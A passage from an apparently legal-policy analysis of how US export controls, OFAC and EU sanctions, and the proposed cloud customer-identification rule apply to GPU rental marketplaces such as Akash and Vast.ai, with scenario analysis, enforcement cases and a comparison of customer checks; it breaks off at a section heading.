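A separate part of the rule limits where new hosts can set up by requiring a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. The requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips, so a Malaysian firm that wants to buy H100s and offer them on Akash now needs BIS's permission even if all its renters will be Canadian. According to Holland & Knight, a similar requirement with different exceptions now applies to the United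 Arab Emirates.

### A Shanghai laboratory rents 64 H100s in Germany

The laboratory is a restricted company, and Germany is not one of the countries where chips need a licence for every foreign buyer, so whether this rental needs a licence depends on the threshold. The 64 H100s come to 1,013,248 TPP, about 8 percent of the limit, so this rental on its own does not require a licence under § 744.24.

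Whether a rental exceeds the limit may depend on the data centre's other customers. The rule refers to computing power provided to restricted "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the total as the access that such companies receive at the data centre. On that reading, twelve unconnected Chinese laboratories renting 64 H100s each would together use 768 and put the operator just over the limit. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which suggests a separate limit for each company. BIS could settle the question in the final rule. Until then, an operator who wants to be safe has to add up the computing power used by all its restricted customers at the data centre.

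The older provision, § 744.23, may be a bigger problem for a small host. BIS now says that chips are "for an entity" when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS gives no minimum size for a data centre. If the laboratory rents 64 of the 5,000 H100s at a large German site, it uses about 1 percent and does not meet the test. If it rents them from a firm that owns 100, it uses 64 percent and might be the primary user. A home host with a single covered card would exceed the 50 percent threshold with any customer, if a home computer counts as a data centre.

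BIS probably did not have such small hosts in mind, and they would have a reasonable defence. The 2023 provision applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip for a restricted company, and a host who bought H100s to rent to anyone did not buy them for this laboratory. BIS would have to argue that the rental itself changed the chips' use and was therefore a new transfer, as it argues for large rentals in the new rule. Even so, a small host has some reason to worry about BIS's reading of the old provision, although its rentals are far below the new rule's limit.

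### The same laboratory rents 900 H100s from 30 unrelated hosts

If each host supplies 30 GPUs, the laboratory has 14,248,800 TPP in total, well over the limit, but each host provides only 474,960, or about 4 percent of the limit. The licence requirement in § 744.24 therefore depends on whether the 30 hosts are linked data centres.

The machines on Akash probably do not count as one pooled resource. Each host runs its own machines, sets its own price and is technically connected to the others only through the shared ledger. The ledger records who rented what, but it does not move jobs from busy hosts to idle ones or copy data between them.

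A marketplace that does more than match buyers and sellers would be closer to the definition. Aethir advertises that it connects customers to the nearest available GPUs. If it also spreads one customer's work over many sites and shifts it as demand changes, it balances workloads much as the definition describes. Legal 500 warns that a "distributed cloud architecture" can fall within the rule if the data centres operate as a unified pool. Katten gives suppliers similar advice about opaque resellers and brokers.

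The renter could also link the sites. Training one model on all 900 GPUs would be technically difficult because they are spread across 30 sites, and the laboratory would have to install software that passes data among them. The sites would then share a workload. The definition can be read to cover this, but it seems to describe how the operators have connected their facilities. The broader reading would make each host responsible for a network that it did not build and perhaps cannot see. The narrower reading would let a restricted company avoid the threshold by doing the networking itself, which is the kind of evasion BIS wanted to prevent.

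Even if the sites were linked, each host would need to know about the total, and the laboratory could hide it on Akash by using 30 wallets. Vast.ai would know the total if the laboratory used a single account. Vast.ai does not own the chips, but WilmerHale interprets the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. BIS could argue that Vast.ai is responsible because it contracts with the renter and can end the rental. Vast.ai could reply that each host controls its own hardware and can unplug it.

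A laboratory that splits its order across hosts and takes all 30 GPUs from each keeps every host far below the threshold in § 744.24. But the laboratory is then the exclusive user of each host's GPUs, which may put every host in violation of the older provision, § 744.23, as BIS reads it.

### The same laboratory rents 900 H100s in Texas

The chips' location decides this case in the laboratory's favour. Both provisions apply to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that a data centre buys and installs in Texas have not left the United States. National Law Review notes that BIS's guidance on customer checks also refers to "the foreign data center". The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but there still has to be an export, reexport or transfer.

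A Shanghai laboratory can therefore rent 900 H100s in Texas without a licence under § 744.24, but it needs a licence to rent them from one German data centre. That gives Chinese customers a reason to move to American data centres, as Tan expected. On Akash, a renter can specify a preferred location in its order, so a restricted company could choose American hosts and stay outside the export rule. Sanctions law might still prevent a particular deal.

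The laboratory could then take the finished model home. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy). According to Holland & Knight, the new rule deletes that control. Closing this route would therefore probably require a new law, or a rule about American cloud providers issued under another legal authority.

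### An unidentified wallet rents GPUs

Here, the host's knowledge affects the result only if the host is large. A host in Germany with eight H100s has a combined TPP of 126,656, so a customer who rented all eight would have less than 2 percent of the threshold in § 744.24. If its machines are not linked to others, the host can be sure that the rental falls below the threshold without knowing who owns the wallet. A chip supplier could get the same assurance by counting the host's GPUs instead of asking for its customer records.

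The position is different for a host with 1,000 H100s. Suppose one wallet rents 800 of them, with a total TPP of 12,665,600. If the wallet belongs to a restricted company, the host needs a licence. But most people and companies are not restricted, and an anonymous payment does not by itself create a high probability that this customer is, though other signs might. The host would find it harder to plead ignorance if it saw Chinese-language files, logins during Shanghai working hours and a request for the largest possible cluster, or if it turned off its logs to avoid finding out.

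The presumption of knowledge applies first to the host's supplier. When the host orders another 200 H100s, the supplier has to ask about the host's customers. It can't learn from a wallet address who owns or controls a renter, so it must either resolve the doubt or treat the shipment as one that needs a licence. The host might satisfy the supplier by promising never to rent more than 700 H100s in total to customers it cannot identify. If the supplier refuses to deliver, the host will have to stop renting to anonymous customers or go without the new chips.

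It is less clear whether the presumption also applies to the host's own rentals. BIS addresses it to the party that exports, reexports or transfers a chip, after a data centre has failed to provide information. A host renting out chips it already has is both the data centre and the party making any transfer, so applying the presumption would mean treating the host as having failed to inform itself. On a narrow reading, only the ordinary test of knowledge applies to these rentals. A host that already has all the chips it wants would then be under much less pressure than one that needs to buy more.

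BIS can remove the doubt in individual cases by informing a company that specified items need a licence because of the risk that they will end up in a prohibited use. After such a notice, the company can no longer claim ignorance. BIS could send one to a large host or to the firm behind a marketplace such as Vast.ai. On a permissionless network, it would have to identify and notify each host individually, and some may be as hard to identify as the renters.

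### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's legal case is strongest when a supplier ships chips to a foreign data centre knowing that the centre will serve restricted companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS's governing statute, lets the agency control exports, reexports and transfers of items, and BIS has long restricted shipments according to their end use. It calls the new control "a logical extension" of its restrictions on supplying chips to restricted companies. The supplier is exporting a physical item, so this part of the rule does not depend on treating the rental of computing power as an export.

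BIS has a weaker case when the chips are already in place and a foreign operator takes on a restricted customer. BIS treats this as a transfer because the chips' end use has changed. But in practice it is regulating a foreign company's sale of a service, which its old opinions put outside the EAR. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority and doubts that the 2018 Act supports all of that expansion. The firm also could not identify a prohibition that would make the 90-day licences for existing customers necessary.

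The Remote Access Security Act makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already has authority over rented GPU time. According to WilmerHale, the agency had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers, and it has not become law. BIS can reply that an agency may ask for clear authority to avoid lawsuits even if it believes it already has enough. A bill's failure is also weak evidence of what an act passed eight years earlier means, and this bill had overwhelming support in the House.

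It is harder to accept BIS's current position that the 2023 provision "has never been limited" to restricted companies that receive or directly use the chips. BIS also urges companies that violated the provision to report themselves. Its best argument is the wording, since a rule about chips "for" a company can naturally cover more than chips sent "to" it, and a data centre built to serve a single Chinese customer is fairly described as being for that customer. The May 2026 guidance also gives BIS some support, because the agency would have no reason to let operators continue "until further notice" unless it thought it could stop them.

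But in 2023 BIS was still asking the public how to deal with rented computing power, and Egan and Heim's letter that December answered that request. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". A company that followed the published opinions would have a strong argument that it had no fair warning. BIS's position is even weaker on the more-than-50-percent figure, because a company could not have worked it out from the words "for an entity".

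The rule would be hard to challenge in court because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the ordinary process for court review. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, or make that argument in its defence if BIS tried to punish it. Few suppliers will want to be the test case, since they depend on BIS for other licences. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comments to contest the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

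The rule's legal basis is weakest where it covers renting out chips a host already has. That part matters most for marketplaces, because hosts usually have their chips before they know who will rent them. If a court struck down only that part, suppliers would still have to ask about a data centre's customers before shipping new chips, but a host with 1,000 H100s already installed could rent them all to a Shanghai laboratory without a BIS licence, unless the 2023 provision turned out to mean what BIS now claims.

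## Whether sanctions law and cloud identification duties bind a marketplace

Sanctions apply even to the small rentals that the remote-access rule doesn't cover. But they bar far fewer renters than the export rule does, and they don't require anyone to ask renters for their names. The cloud identification rule would require American providers to do so, but the Commerce Department has apparently never finished it.

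### What OFAC prohibits

An American must freeze any property they hold that belongs to someone on OFAC's list, and may not sell that person anything, including a service such as GPU time. In embargoed territories, among them Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Crimea, the restrictions also cover people who are not on the list, so an American generally may not rent a GPU to an unlisted student in Tehran. "American" here includes any company organised in the United States and anyone physically in the country.

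Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, the shares of several sanctioned owners count together. If one sanctioned businessman owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 20 percent, Americans may not deal with the firm, even if it is not on any sanctions list itself, so a host who checked only the firm's name would miss the restriction.

China is not under an embargo of this kind. An American can rent GPUs to a Shanghai laboratory without violating sanctions if OFAC has not listed the laboratory and listed persons do not own it. This is true even if the laboratory is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, because that list restricts exports. Sanctions therefore don't cover most of the Chinese customers who worry supporters of export controls.

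Where sanctions apply, civil liability is strict, meaning that OFAC can impose a civil penalty without showing that the American knew, or should have known, who the customer was. A host therefore cannot escape civil liability because the renter was only a wallet address, though its ignorance may reduce the penalty. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation.

OFAC does not generally require companies to identify their customers. It encourages them to adopt controls that match their risks, and leaves them liable if the controls fail. An American marketplace may accept anonymous wallets as long as none belongs to a sanctioned person, but it has no way of knowing whether one does.

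### BitGo and BitPay

OFAC's settlements with two crypto companies give some idea of what that risk costs. According to OFAC (2020), BitGo, a California company that ran online wallets, processed 183 transactions between March 2015 and December 2019 for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. The transactions came to $9,127.79, or about $50 each. BitGo recorded the internet addresses its users logged in from, but it used them only for security and never checked whether they were in sanctioned places.

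Until April 2018, BitGo let individuals open an account with just a name and an email address. It then began asking new users which country they were in, but generally accepted their answers without checking. OFAC was not satisfied, because BitGo's own login records contradicted some of those answers. A marketplace is in much the same position if it relies on a clause in its terms of service while its server logs show connections from Tehran.

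The maximum penalty was about $53 million. OFAC considered the case "non-egregious" and started from $183,000, or $1,000 per transaction. It then gave BitGo credit for being fairly small, cooperating and improving its controls, and BitGo agreed to pay $98,830, nearly eleven times the value of the transactions. BitGo now blocks internet addresses from sanctioned places and checks its accounts against OFAC's list, which includes some crypto wallet addresses.

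BitPay processes crypto payments for merchants, so it stands between buyers and sellers, as a marketplace does. Customers in sanctioned places used it to pay about $129,000 to merchants in the United States and elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC's First Enforcement Actions Against Digital Currency Service Providers*. BitPay had screened the merchants but not their customers, although it had information about their locations. In February 2021 it agreed to pay $507,375 to settle with OFAC.

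A GPU marketplace could easily make BitPay's mistake, because it has a commercial reason to vet hosts and much less reason to vet renters. Akash's audits and uptime records, for example, cover only hosts.

A company that kept no logs would still be strictly liable, and throwing away the data would mainly make violations harder to discover. OFAC counted BitGo's location data against the company because the data gave it reason to know where its users were, but OFAC also counted the lack of suitable controls. Neither company fought OFAC in court, so the settlements are better evidence of what OFAC will pursue than of what a judge would uphold.

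### One rental to a listed person

Suppose a listed Russian arms dealer creates a new wallet and rents an H100 on Akash for two days. At the advertised price he pays about $64.

If the host is in Ohio, they have provided a service to a listed person and are liable. If OFAC treated the host as it treated BitGo, the penalty calculation would start at $1,000. OFAC can close a small case with a warning letter, and it probably would for a hobbyist who did not know the renter was listed. The host could have compared the wallet with the addresses on OFAC's list, but a new wallet would not be on it. The host's machine also receives an internet address when the renter sends the job description. The address could show that a renter is in Iran if the renter took no precautions, but it would not identify an arms dealer in Dubai.

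On Vast.ai, the obvious enforcement target would be the company, which has the contract with the renter. An American host who supplied the machine would also risk liability, even though the host had no chance to learn the renter's name.

When a renter buys credit by card on the Akash Console website, the site's operator is in a position somewhat like BitPay's, because it takes part in the payment and can see who is paying. If the arms dealer uses his own wallet software and never visits the website, the operator has done nothing for him in particular. OFAC could argue that maintaining the network's software is a service to everyone who uses it, but that would stretch the meaning of "service" a long way, particularly if the software is free for anyone to copy.

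The holders of Akash's token vote on changes to the network but take no part in individual rentals. To penalise them, the government would first have to treat them as one organisation that provides GPU time. A federal court in California did something similar in 2023, when it treated the Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran a crypto trading system, as an association that a regulator could sue. Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki, so the ruling is a weak precedent. It also concerned commodities law, and the regulator sued the group rather than each person who had ever held a token.

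OFAC's basic prohibition covers Americans, so it does not apply to a Polish host. A foreigner can still break US law by causing an American to violate sanctions, for example by routing a forbidden payment through an American company. OFAC can also add foreigners to its sanctions list for giving material support to listed persons. Neither is likely for a host with one GPU and an anonymous customer. If no American company handles the payment or the machine, quite possibly nobody is liable to OFAC for the rental.

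### The same rental under EU law

The Polish host does have to obey EU sanctions, which bind EU citizens, companies organised in the EU, and others for the business they do there. The EU has its own sanctions list and forbids people to make money or "economic resources" available to anyone on it. Economic resources are assets that the listed person could use to obtain money, goods or services. A rented GPU arguably qualifies, since the renter could use it to earn crypto.

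The EU restricts computing services for Russia more than the United States does. In October 2025 it added AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing to the services that EU firms may not provide to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia, whether or not the customer is on a sanctions list. A Moscow software company that could rent an American cluster without violating OFAC's list-based sanctions may therefore be unable to rent one in Warsaw. The ban applies to companies and other organisations, but not to individuals renting for themselves. It is unclear whether a single gaming card counts as high-performance computing.

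However, the EU's main regulation on trade with Russia excuses people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. A Polish host that sees only a wallet address and a Brazilian IP address therefore has a good defence. A host in Ohio would not have that defence against a US civil penalty. The defence is much weaker if the Polish host's logs show many connections from Moscow. Turning off the logs may not help, because the EU also prohibits taking part in a deal while knowing that it may evade the sanctions and accepting that possibility.

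The more anonymous a renter on Akash is, the harder it is to show that an honest European host should have suspected anything. But an American host faces strict liability, so it has a reason to worry even about customers it knows nothing about.

### What the Tornado Cash ruling protects

If the people around a network are hard to hold liable, the government might try to sanction the network itself. In August 2022, OFAC added Tornado Cash, a mixing service on the Ethereum blockchain, to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. The service pooled many users' crypto so that outsiders could not easily match deposits with withdrawals. It ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain.

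A group of users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* a federal appeals court ruled for them on 26 November 2024. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains that the court found OFAC had exceeded its powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that these smart contracts were not property, since nobody could own them, change them or keep others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

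A compute marketplace would have trouble using this ruling, which concerned immutable smart contracts. The Yale Journal on Regulation distinguishes these contracts, which nobody can alter or remove, from contracts that somebody manages and may change. Akash's token holders vote on changes to its software, and the network plans to move to a different blockchain, so it would be hard to claim that nobody controls the software.

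Tornado Cash's programs could perform the entire mixing service, but a marketplace with immutable software would still need GPUs to train a model, and each GPU has an owner who can disconnect it. OFAC can list that owner and block the GPU as property. The Tornado Cash ruling also did not decide whether an American may provide services to a listed person through software that no one owns. The Ohio host would be just as liable if all of Akash's code were permanent.

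The ruling may protect a marketplace's order book. If a future marketplace matched renters with hosts entirely through immutable contracts, OFAC would struggle to ban Americans from using it by adding the contracts to its sanctions list. The Fifth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so another appeals court could disagree. Congress could also change the definition of property.

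### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The *Van Loon* ruling did not settle whether a developer can be guilty of a crime for running such a service. Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, went on trial in New York in 2025 on three conspiracy charges (Protos, *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*). In August, the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, a service that moves money for others, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

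Roman Storm's lawyers have asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to throw out his conviction, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. At a hearing in April 2026, covered in Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, they said he had updated and maintained a lawful business that ordinary people used, which did not make him responsible for its criminal users. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute objected that the government never specified how much criminal use turns lawful work on a tool into a crime.

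Failla had not ruled on the motion when she moved the retrial on the two open charges to 26 April 2027, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for the count on which Storm was convicted. His lawyers also rely on a unanimous Supreme Court decision from March 2026 about an internet provider whose users infringed copyright. The Court held that knowing about the infringement does not make a provider liable unless it also intends it, for example by encouraging it or designing a service for it. That reasoning could help developers of all kinds of networks, but the judge may find that it doesn't apply outside copyright law.

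The existing conviction has little direct relevance to a compute marketplace, which rents out machines instead of moving money. The closest thing to money transmission on Akash is the escrow software, which passes deposits from renters to hosts.

The unresolved sanctions charge is more relevant. According to Protos, prosecutors say Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after OFAC listed it. An appeals court has found that listing unlawful, so it may be a poor basis for the charge. But prosecutors also say that North Korea's Lazarus Group laundered stolen crypto through the service, and OFAC has listed that group separately. A conviction for knowingly serving Lazarus would be a warning to anyone who runs a GPU marketplace's website, collects money from it and learns that a listed group is renting there. It would be a much weaker warning to a programmer who only publishes code. An acquittal would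 not help hosts much, because OFAC can fine them without proving intent.

### What the cloud identification rule would require

The law described so far punishes Americans for renting to prohibited customers but does not require them to check who their customers are. The cloud identification rule would require American providers to identify their customers.

The cloud identification proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The order told the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for checking foreign customers, including any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", according to the proposal's preamble in the Federal Register (2024). The department took its first formal step that September with an advance notice in the Federal Register (2021). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order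 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and the department combined the two orders' requirements in its January 2024 proposal.

The proposal would make each American provider write and follow a customer identification programme. The provider would first check whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, it would not have to do anything more. For a foreign customer, it would have to collect and verify identifying details before opening the account. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) includes a crypto wallet address among the acceptable payment details. A renter could therefore pay from a wallet, but the provider would still need a "reasonable belief" that it knew the renter's true identity. The programme would have to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if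 it couldn't form that belief.

A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The Singapore firm with a Shenzhen parent would have to name the people who own or control that parent, but the identity programme would not then stop it from renting. The department could separately restrict or forbid accounts for foreign persons or places associated with cyberattacks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes.

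### Whether a marketplace fits the definitions

The definition of an infrastructure as a service (IaaS) product covers computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice, whether a whole machine or a share of one. An Akash container and a Vast.ai machine both easily qualify.

A provider is any US person that offers such a product. AGORA's text sets no minimum size, so the definition covers a hobbyist in Ohio who rents out a single gaming computer. The hobbyist's programme could be simpler than Amazon's, but it would still have to meet every minimum requirement, including verifying foreign renters.

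The hobbyist's best argument against having to identify renters is the definition of a customer as someone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. An account is a "formal business relationship" in which the provider's dealings with the customer are on record. Akash's ledger records the dealings, but a 50-minute lease between two wallets may not be a formal business relationship. If it isn't, the renter never becomes a customer and the host never has to ask for a name. The department surely didn't intend to exempt the least formal sellers, and it could close this gap in a final rule.

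Vast.ai would find it harder to avoid the identification duty, because it sells computing under its own contract, keeps accounts and records payments. It is less clear whether the duty covers machines abroad, since it applies to products that a US person owns or that operate in the United States. If the product is the service that Vast.ai sells, the company owns it and must check every customer. If the product is the hardware, a Czech host's computer in Czechia falls outside the rule. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a hacker is renting from an American company wherever the machine is.

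Whether Akash Console is bound depends on what it means to "offer" computing. A website that sells credit and arranges a deployment might do so, but the token holders do not, since they have no contract with the renter.

The rule would not cover a German host who owns the machines, but a German who rents servers from an American cloud and lists them on Akash would be a foreign reseller. The American cloud would have to make sure the reseller also ran an identity programme. The rule could therefore cover some hosts that US law otherwise has trouble reaching, but only if the cloud company noticed the reselling.

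The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, or i2Coalition (2024), objected that the definition of a provider ignores who has access to customer information. On Vast.ai, for example, an American host could count as a provider and have to verify renters whose details only Vast.ai holds. On Akash, perhaps nobody holds those details. Putting the duty on American hosts would also send anonymous renters to foreign hosts, which the rule would cover only if they were resellers.

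The duty to report large training runs would matter less to most marketplaces. It would apply to models that could help with cyberattacks and that met technical conditions the department would set later. The proposal uses the export rules' definition of knowledge, so a provider could not ignore strong signs of such a run. But a host with eight GPUs is unlikely to see one, and if a renter spread a run over many hosts, each would see only a fragment.

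### A proposal without a final rule

The legal basis for the reporting duty has also weakened. President Trump revoked Order 14110, which was behind the AI reports, on 20 January 2025, according to a White House notice from March 2026. The same notice extends the national emergency over cyberattacks and includes Order 13984 among the measures taken under it, so the president's instruction to identify foreign cloud customers appears to stand.

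The identity rule still seems to be pending. In February 2026, a tracker's entry for the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no final rule. This is thin evidence, since the tracker could be incomplete and the department could have acted later. But a proposed rule is not binding, so unless the department has issued a final version, neither Vast.ai nor the Ohio host has a duty under it to ask who is renting.

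## Which marketplaces check their customers

While the cloud identification rule is only a proposal, each marketplace largely decides what to ask of renters. Some require only a wallet, and at least one requires a government identity document. Several rely on terms of service in which customers declare that they are not under sanctions. Weak checks matter less when an ordinary cloud would also ask the customer for little, as is often the case for small rentals.

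### Six levels of checking

A company that asks only for a wallet address doesn't learn who the renter is. Self-declaration through a clause in the terms of service may deter an honest student in Tehran, and it gives the company grounds to close an account if it later finds out that the renter lied, but it doesn't help the company detect the lie.

Card payment links a renter to an identity that the issuing bank has checked. It also filters renters by country. Iranian banks do not issue Visa or Mastercard cards, and those issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad in March 2022. But Chinese customers can get international cards fairly easily, and a company card from a Singapore bank does not show that the company's parent is in Shenzhen. A card requirement therefore helps enforce sanctions more than it helps enforce export controls.

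Some companies screen data they already hold. They can compare internet addresses with a list of embargoed territories, as Jetstream2 does, or wallets with the addresses on OFAC's list. Software can do this for every renter at almost no cost, but it mostly catches people who don't try to hide.

Document checks establish who opened the account. The renter uploads a passport or similar document and usually passes a liveness check, a short camera test to show that a real person is present. If the renter is a company, these checks identify only the employee who signed up. To find a parent company in Shenzhen, a marketplace would also need company records and the names of the owners.

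Sellers check customers most closely when the two firms negotiate a contract. The seller's staff can ask who owns the customer, what it plans to run and whether it will sublet the machines. They are more likely than any software to discover a parent company in Shenzhen, but their work would cost more than a seller earns from a $5 rental.

### Company-run marketplaces

San Francisco Compute, or SF Compute, runs a market in which customers buy and resell time on groups of GPUs. Its *Terms of Service* (18 November 2025) require customers to promise that neither they nor their affiliates, directors, employees or agents are located or operating in an embargoed territory or in Belarus, Russia or Venezuela. Customers must also promise that none of these parties is on OFAC's list, the Entity List or the Denied Persons List, which names people whom BIS has barred from export dealings. The promise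 also covers anyone who owns or controls these parties.

This covers more customers than sanctions law does. An unlisted private firm in Moscow could not truthfully sign, even if OFAC's rules would let an American serve it. But the Singapore firm with the Shenzhen parent could truthfully sign, because neither company is on a list and China is not among the named countries. A separate clause offers the service only as far as US export regulations permit, and those regulations now include the remote-access rule. However, the terms predate that rule by a year and don't require customers to say where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

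SF Compute also requires each customer to apply and complete onboarding, and every employee who uses a company's account must apply separately. The terms do not specify what SF Compute checks during onboarding, which could involve anything from a web form to a review of ownership records. Customers pay in advance or by card, and SF Compute may limit how much it accepts by card. Customers need permission to resell unused time, which gives SF Compute a chance to stop a vetted customer from passing machines to someone it hasn't vetted.

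RunPod, another GPU rental company, relies on a similar declaration. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the clause as of 9 July 2026 in its record *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. Customers declare that they are not on "any U.S. or other applicable sanctions or export control-related prohibited party list", which covers the Entity List without naming it. They must also not be in an embargoed territory, or owned or controlled by anyone on a list or in such a territory. The clause excludes the Venezuelan government and everyone who works for it, whereas SF Compute's terms exclude the whole country. According to ConductAtlas, RunPod can suspend or close the account of a customer who makes a false declaration.

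Both companies still name Syria as embargoed, although President Trump ended the general US sanctions programme on the country in June 2025. The mistake is harmless to the companies, since it only makes them turn away customers they could serve. But it suggests that they rarely update these clauses. They missed a well-publicised change to sanctions, so they could also be slow to add the new export rule.

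Vast.ai takes crypto payments through Coinbase and Crypto.com, according to Nanos and colleagues. Those companies may have identified the customer, but they don't necessarily share the customer's documents with Vast.ai. Vast.ai says in its *Privacy Policy* that it logs visitors' internet addresses and may be able to work out their location from them. OFAC counted the same kind of data against BitGo. It is not established whether Vast.ai screens these addresses or has a sanctions clause in its terms.

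Vast.ai deals more closely with its larger customers. Nanos and colleagues found that it supplies clusters, or groups of connected machines, only on request. A renter who wants one has to contact the company, which gives its staff a chance to ask questions that someone renting a single GPU through the website doesn't have to answer.

MicroDC, a much smaller operator, has a stricter written policy. Its *Terms of Service* (March 2026) require both hosts and renters to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check. The terms also exclude people and companies in countries under OFAC sanctions or EU or UN embargoes. MicroDC is obscure and may have few or no customers, so its policy does not show that renters will accept such checks when competitors ask for less.

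### Akash's terms for hosts

Overclock Labs, the company that created Akash, has a separate contract for Homenode, its programme for people who rent out a gaming card at home. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 18 February, apply to people who offer an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 but not to the customers who rent the cards.

To open an account, a host gives a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address, and promises that they are accurate. The terms don't require Overclock to check the name. Akash's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Homenode lists seven outside services that handle users' data for purposes such as login, security and analytics, but none for checking identities or screening for sanctions. Overclock may do some screening itself, and it reserves the right to collect a postal address and phone number as "Compliance Data" before giving access to some features.

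The host also promises not to be a "Prohibited Person" or to act for one. The definition covers:

- anyone on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals;
- citizens and residents of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, the sanctioned regions of Ukraine and other places under Treasury sanctions;
- companies with headquarters in any of those places;
- anyone who uses the service from there.

The definition of a Prohibited Person is stricter than the law in one respect. It includes an Iranian citizen who has lived in Toronto for twenty years, whereas the US embargo mainly covers people who live in Iran. The definition is looser in another respect because it has no ownership test. A Dubai-based firm owned by a sanctioned businessman could sign truthfully if it was not acting on his behalf, even though the Treasury's 50 percent rule would forbid Overclock to deal with it.

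The definition also leaves out the Entity List and the other export-control lists. That omission matters little in a contract with hosts, who supply chips rather than use them. But the same wording in a contract with renters would let a Shanghai laboratory on the Entity List truthfully declare that it was not a Prohibited Person.

The terms make the host responsible for obeying the law and forbid the host to help others use the service illegally. They include no instructions for checking renters and don't entitle the host to any information about them. An honest host will therefore find the obligation hard to act on, except in obvious cases, such as when a renter says he is in Tehran.

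Overclock can close a Homenode account for any reason or none, so the claim of "no de-platforming" is not true of Homenode. However, Overclock could not stop the account holder from offering GPUs on Akash another way.

### Whether the terms bind people who never visit the website

A host who accepts the Homenode terms also accepts the terms of Akash Console, the website where customers who pay by card rent GPUs. The Console terms are a contract, so they bind only the people who agree to them. A renter who reaches the network through other software has no account with Overclock and has not accepted any terms on its websites. The ledger does not record whether a wallet's owner has agreed to any terms.

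The Homenode and Console terms are unlikely to bind a renter who uses only the Akash protocol. American courts generally look for evidence that someone had notice of a website's terms and did something to accept them. Overclock's best argument would be that the Homenode terms cover "software" it provides, and that it writes much of the code that everyone on Akash runs. But that code is open source, so its licence already lets people use it. Sanctions law applies to the renter's dealings with Americans either way.

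OctaSpace, another network on which people rent out computing hardware, tries to bind everyone who uses it. Under its *Terms & Conditions*, a person agrees to the terms by creating an account, installing the host software, connecting a wallet or using the service in any other way. The terms would probably bind a renter who was shown them when connecting a wallet. Even then, OctaSpace might not know who the renter was, in which case it could cut them off but would struggle to sue.

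### Card customers on Akash

Akash used to serve card customers and wallet customers on one website. In April 2026, Akash Network's *Console Split* proposed separating them because new users found two payment systems confusing and developers had to build most features twice. The proposal does not mention sanctions or export controls. Wallet connections left the Console website on 18 May and moved to a separate open-source application, according to Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air*.

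The split still affects which customers Console's operator can check. Console now holds a wallet for each customer who pays by card and signs the transactions, so its operator can link the customer's rentals to an email address and a payment. For these customers, Akash works much like a company-run marketplace. The operator no longer deals with customers who use their own wallets. Beauchamp says the change was to the user interface, not the blockchain. Existing rentals kept running through the change, which confirms that the network does not depend on the website.

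Akash Network said card customers accounted for over 85 percent of spending on Console before the split. The figure excludes anyone who rented without using Console, so the share for the whole network could be much lower. Even so, a substantial part of Akash's business comes from people whom a bank has identified.

Customers can sign up for Akash's Console with a Google or GitHub account or a code sent by email. Akash's help pages are inconsistent about whether the free trial also requires a card. *Getting Started* lists one as compulsory, "for identity verification only", while the *Console Onboarding Guide* says customers can start without one. Akash limits trial customers to GPUs up to Nvidia's RTX 3090, and they must add a payment method to rent an RTX 4090, an H100 or anything similar.

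That division happens to match the export rules. An RTX 3090 performs about 284 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,270, well under the 4,800 at which BIS's chip controls begin. Every GPU that Akash withholds from trial customers is above 4,800. Akash probably drew the line there because those GPUs cost more and attract more abuse. So nobody can rent a controlled chip through Console without a payment method, although a card is weak evidence of whether the customer is a restricted company.

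### The markets side by side

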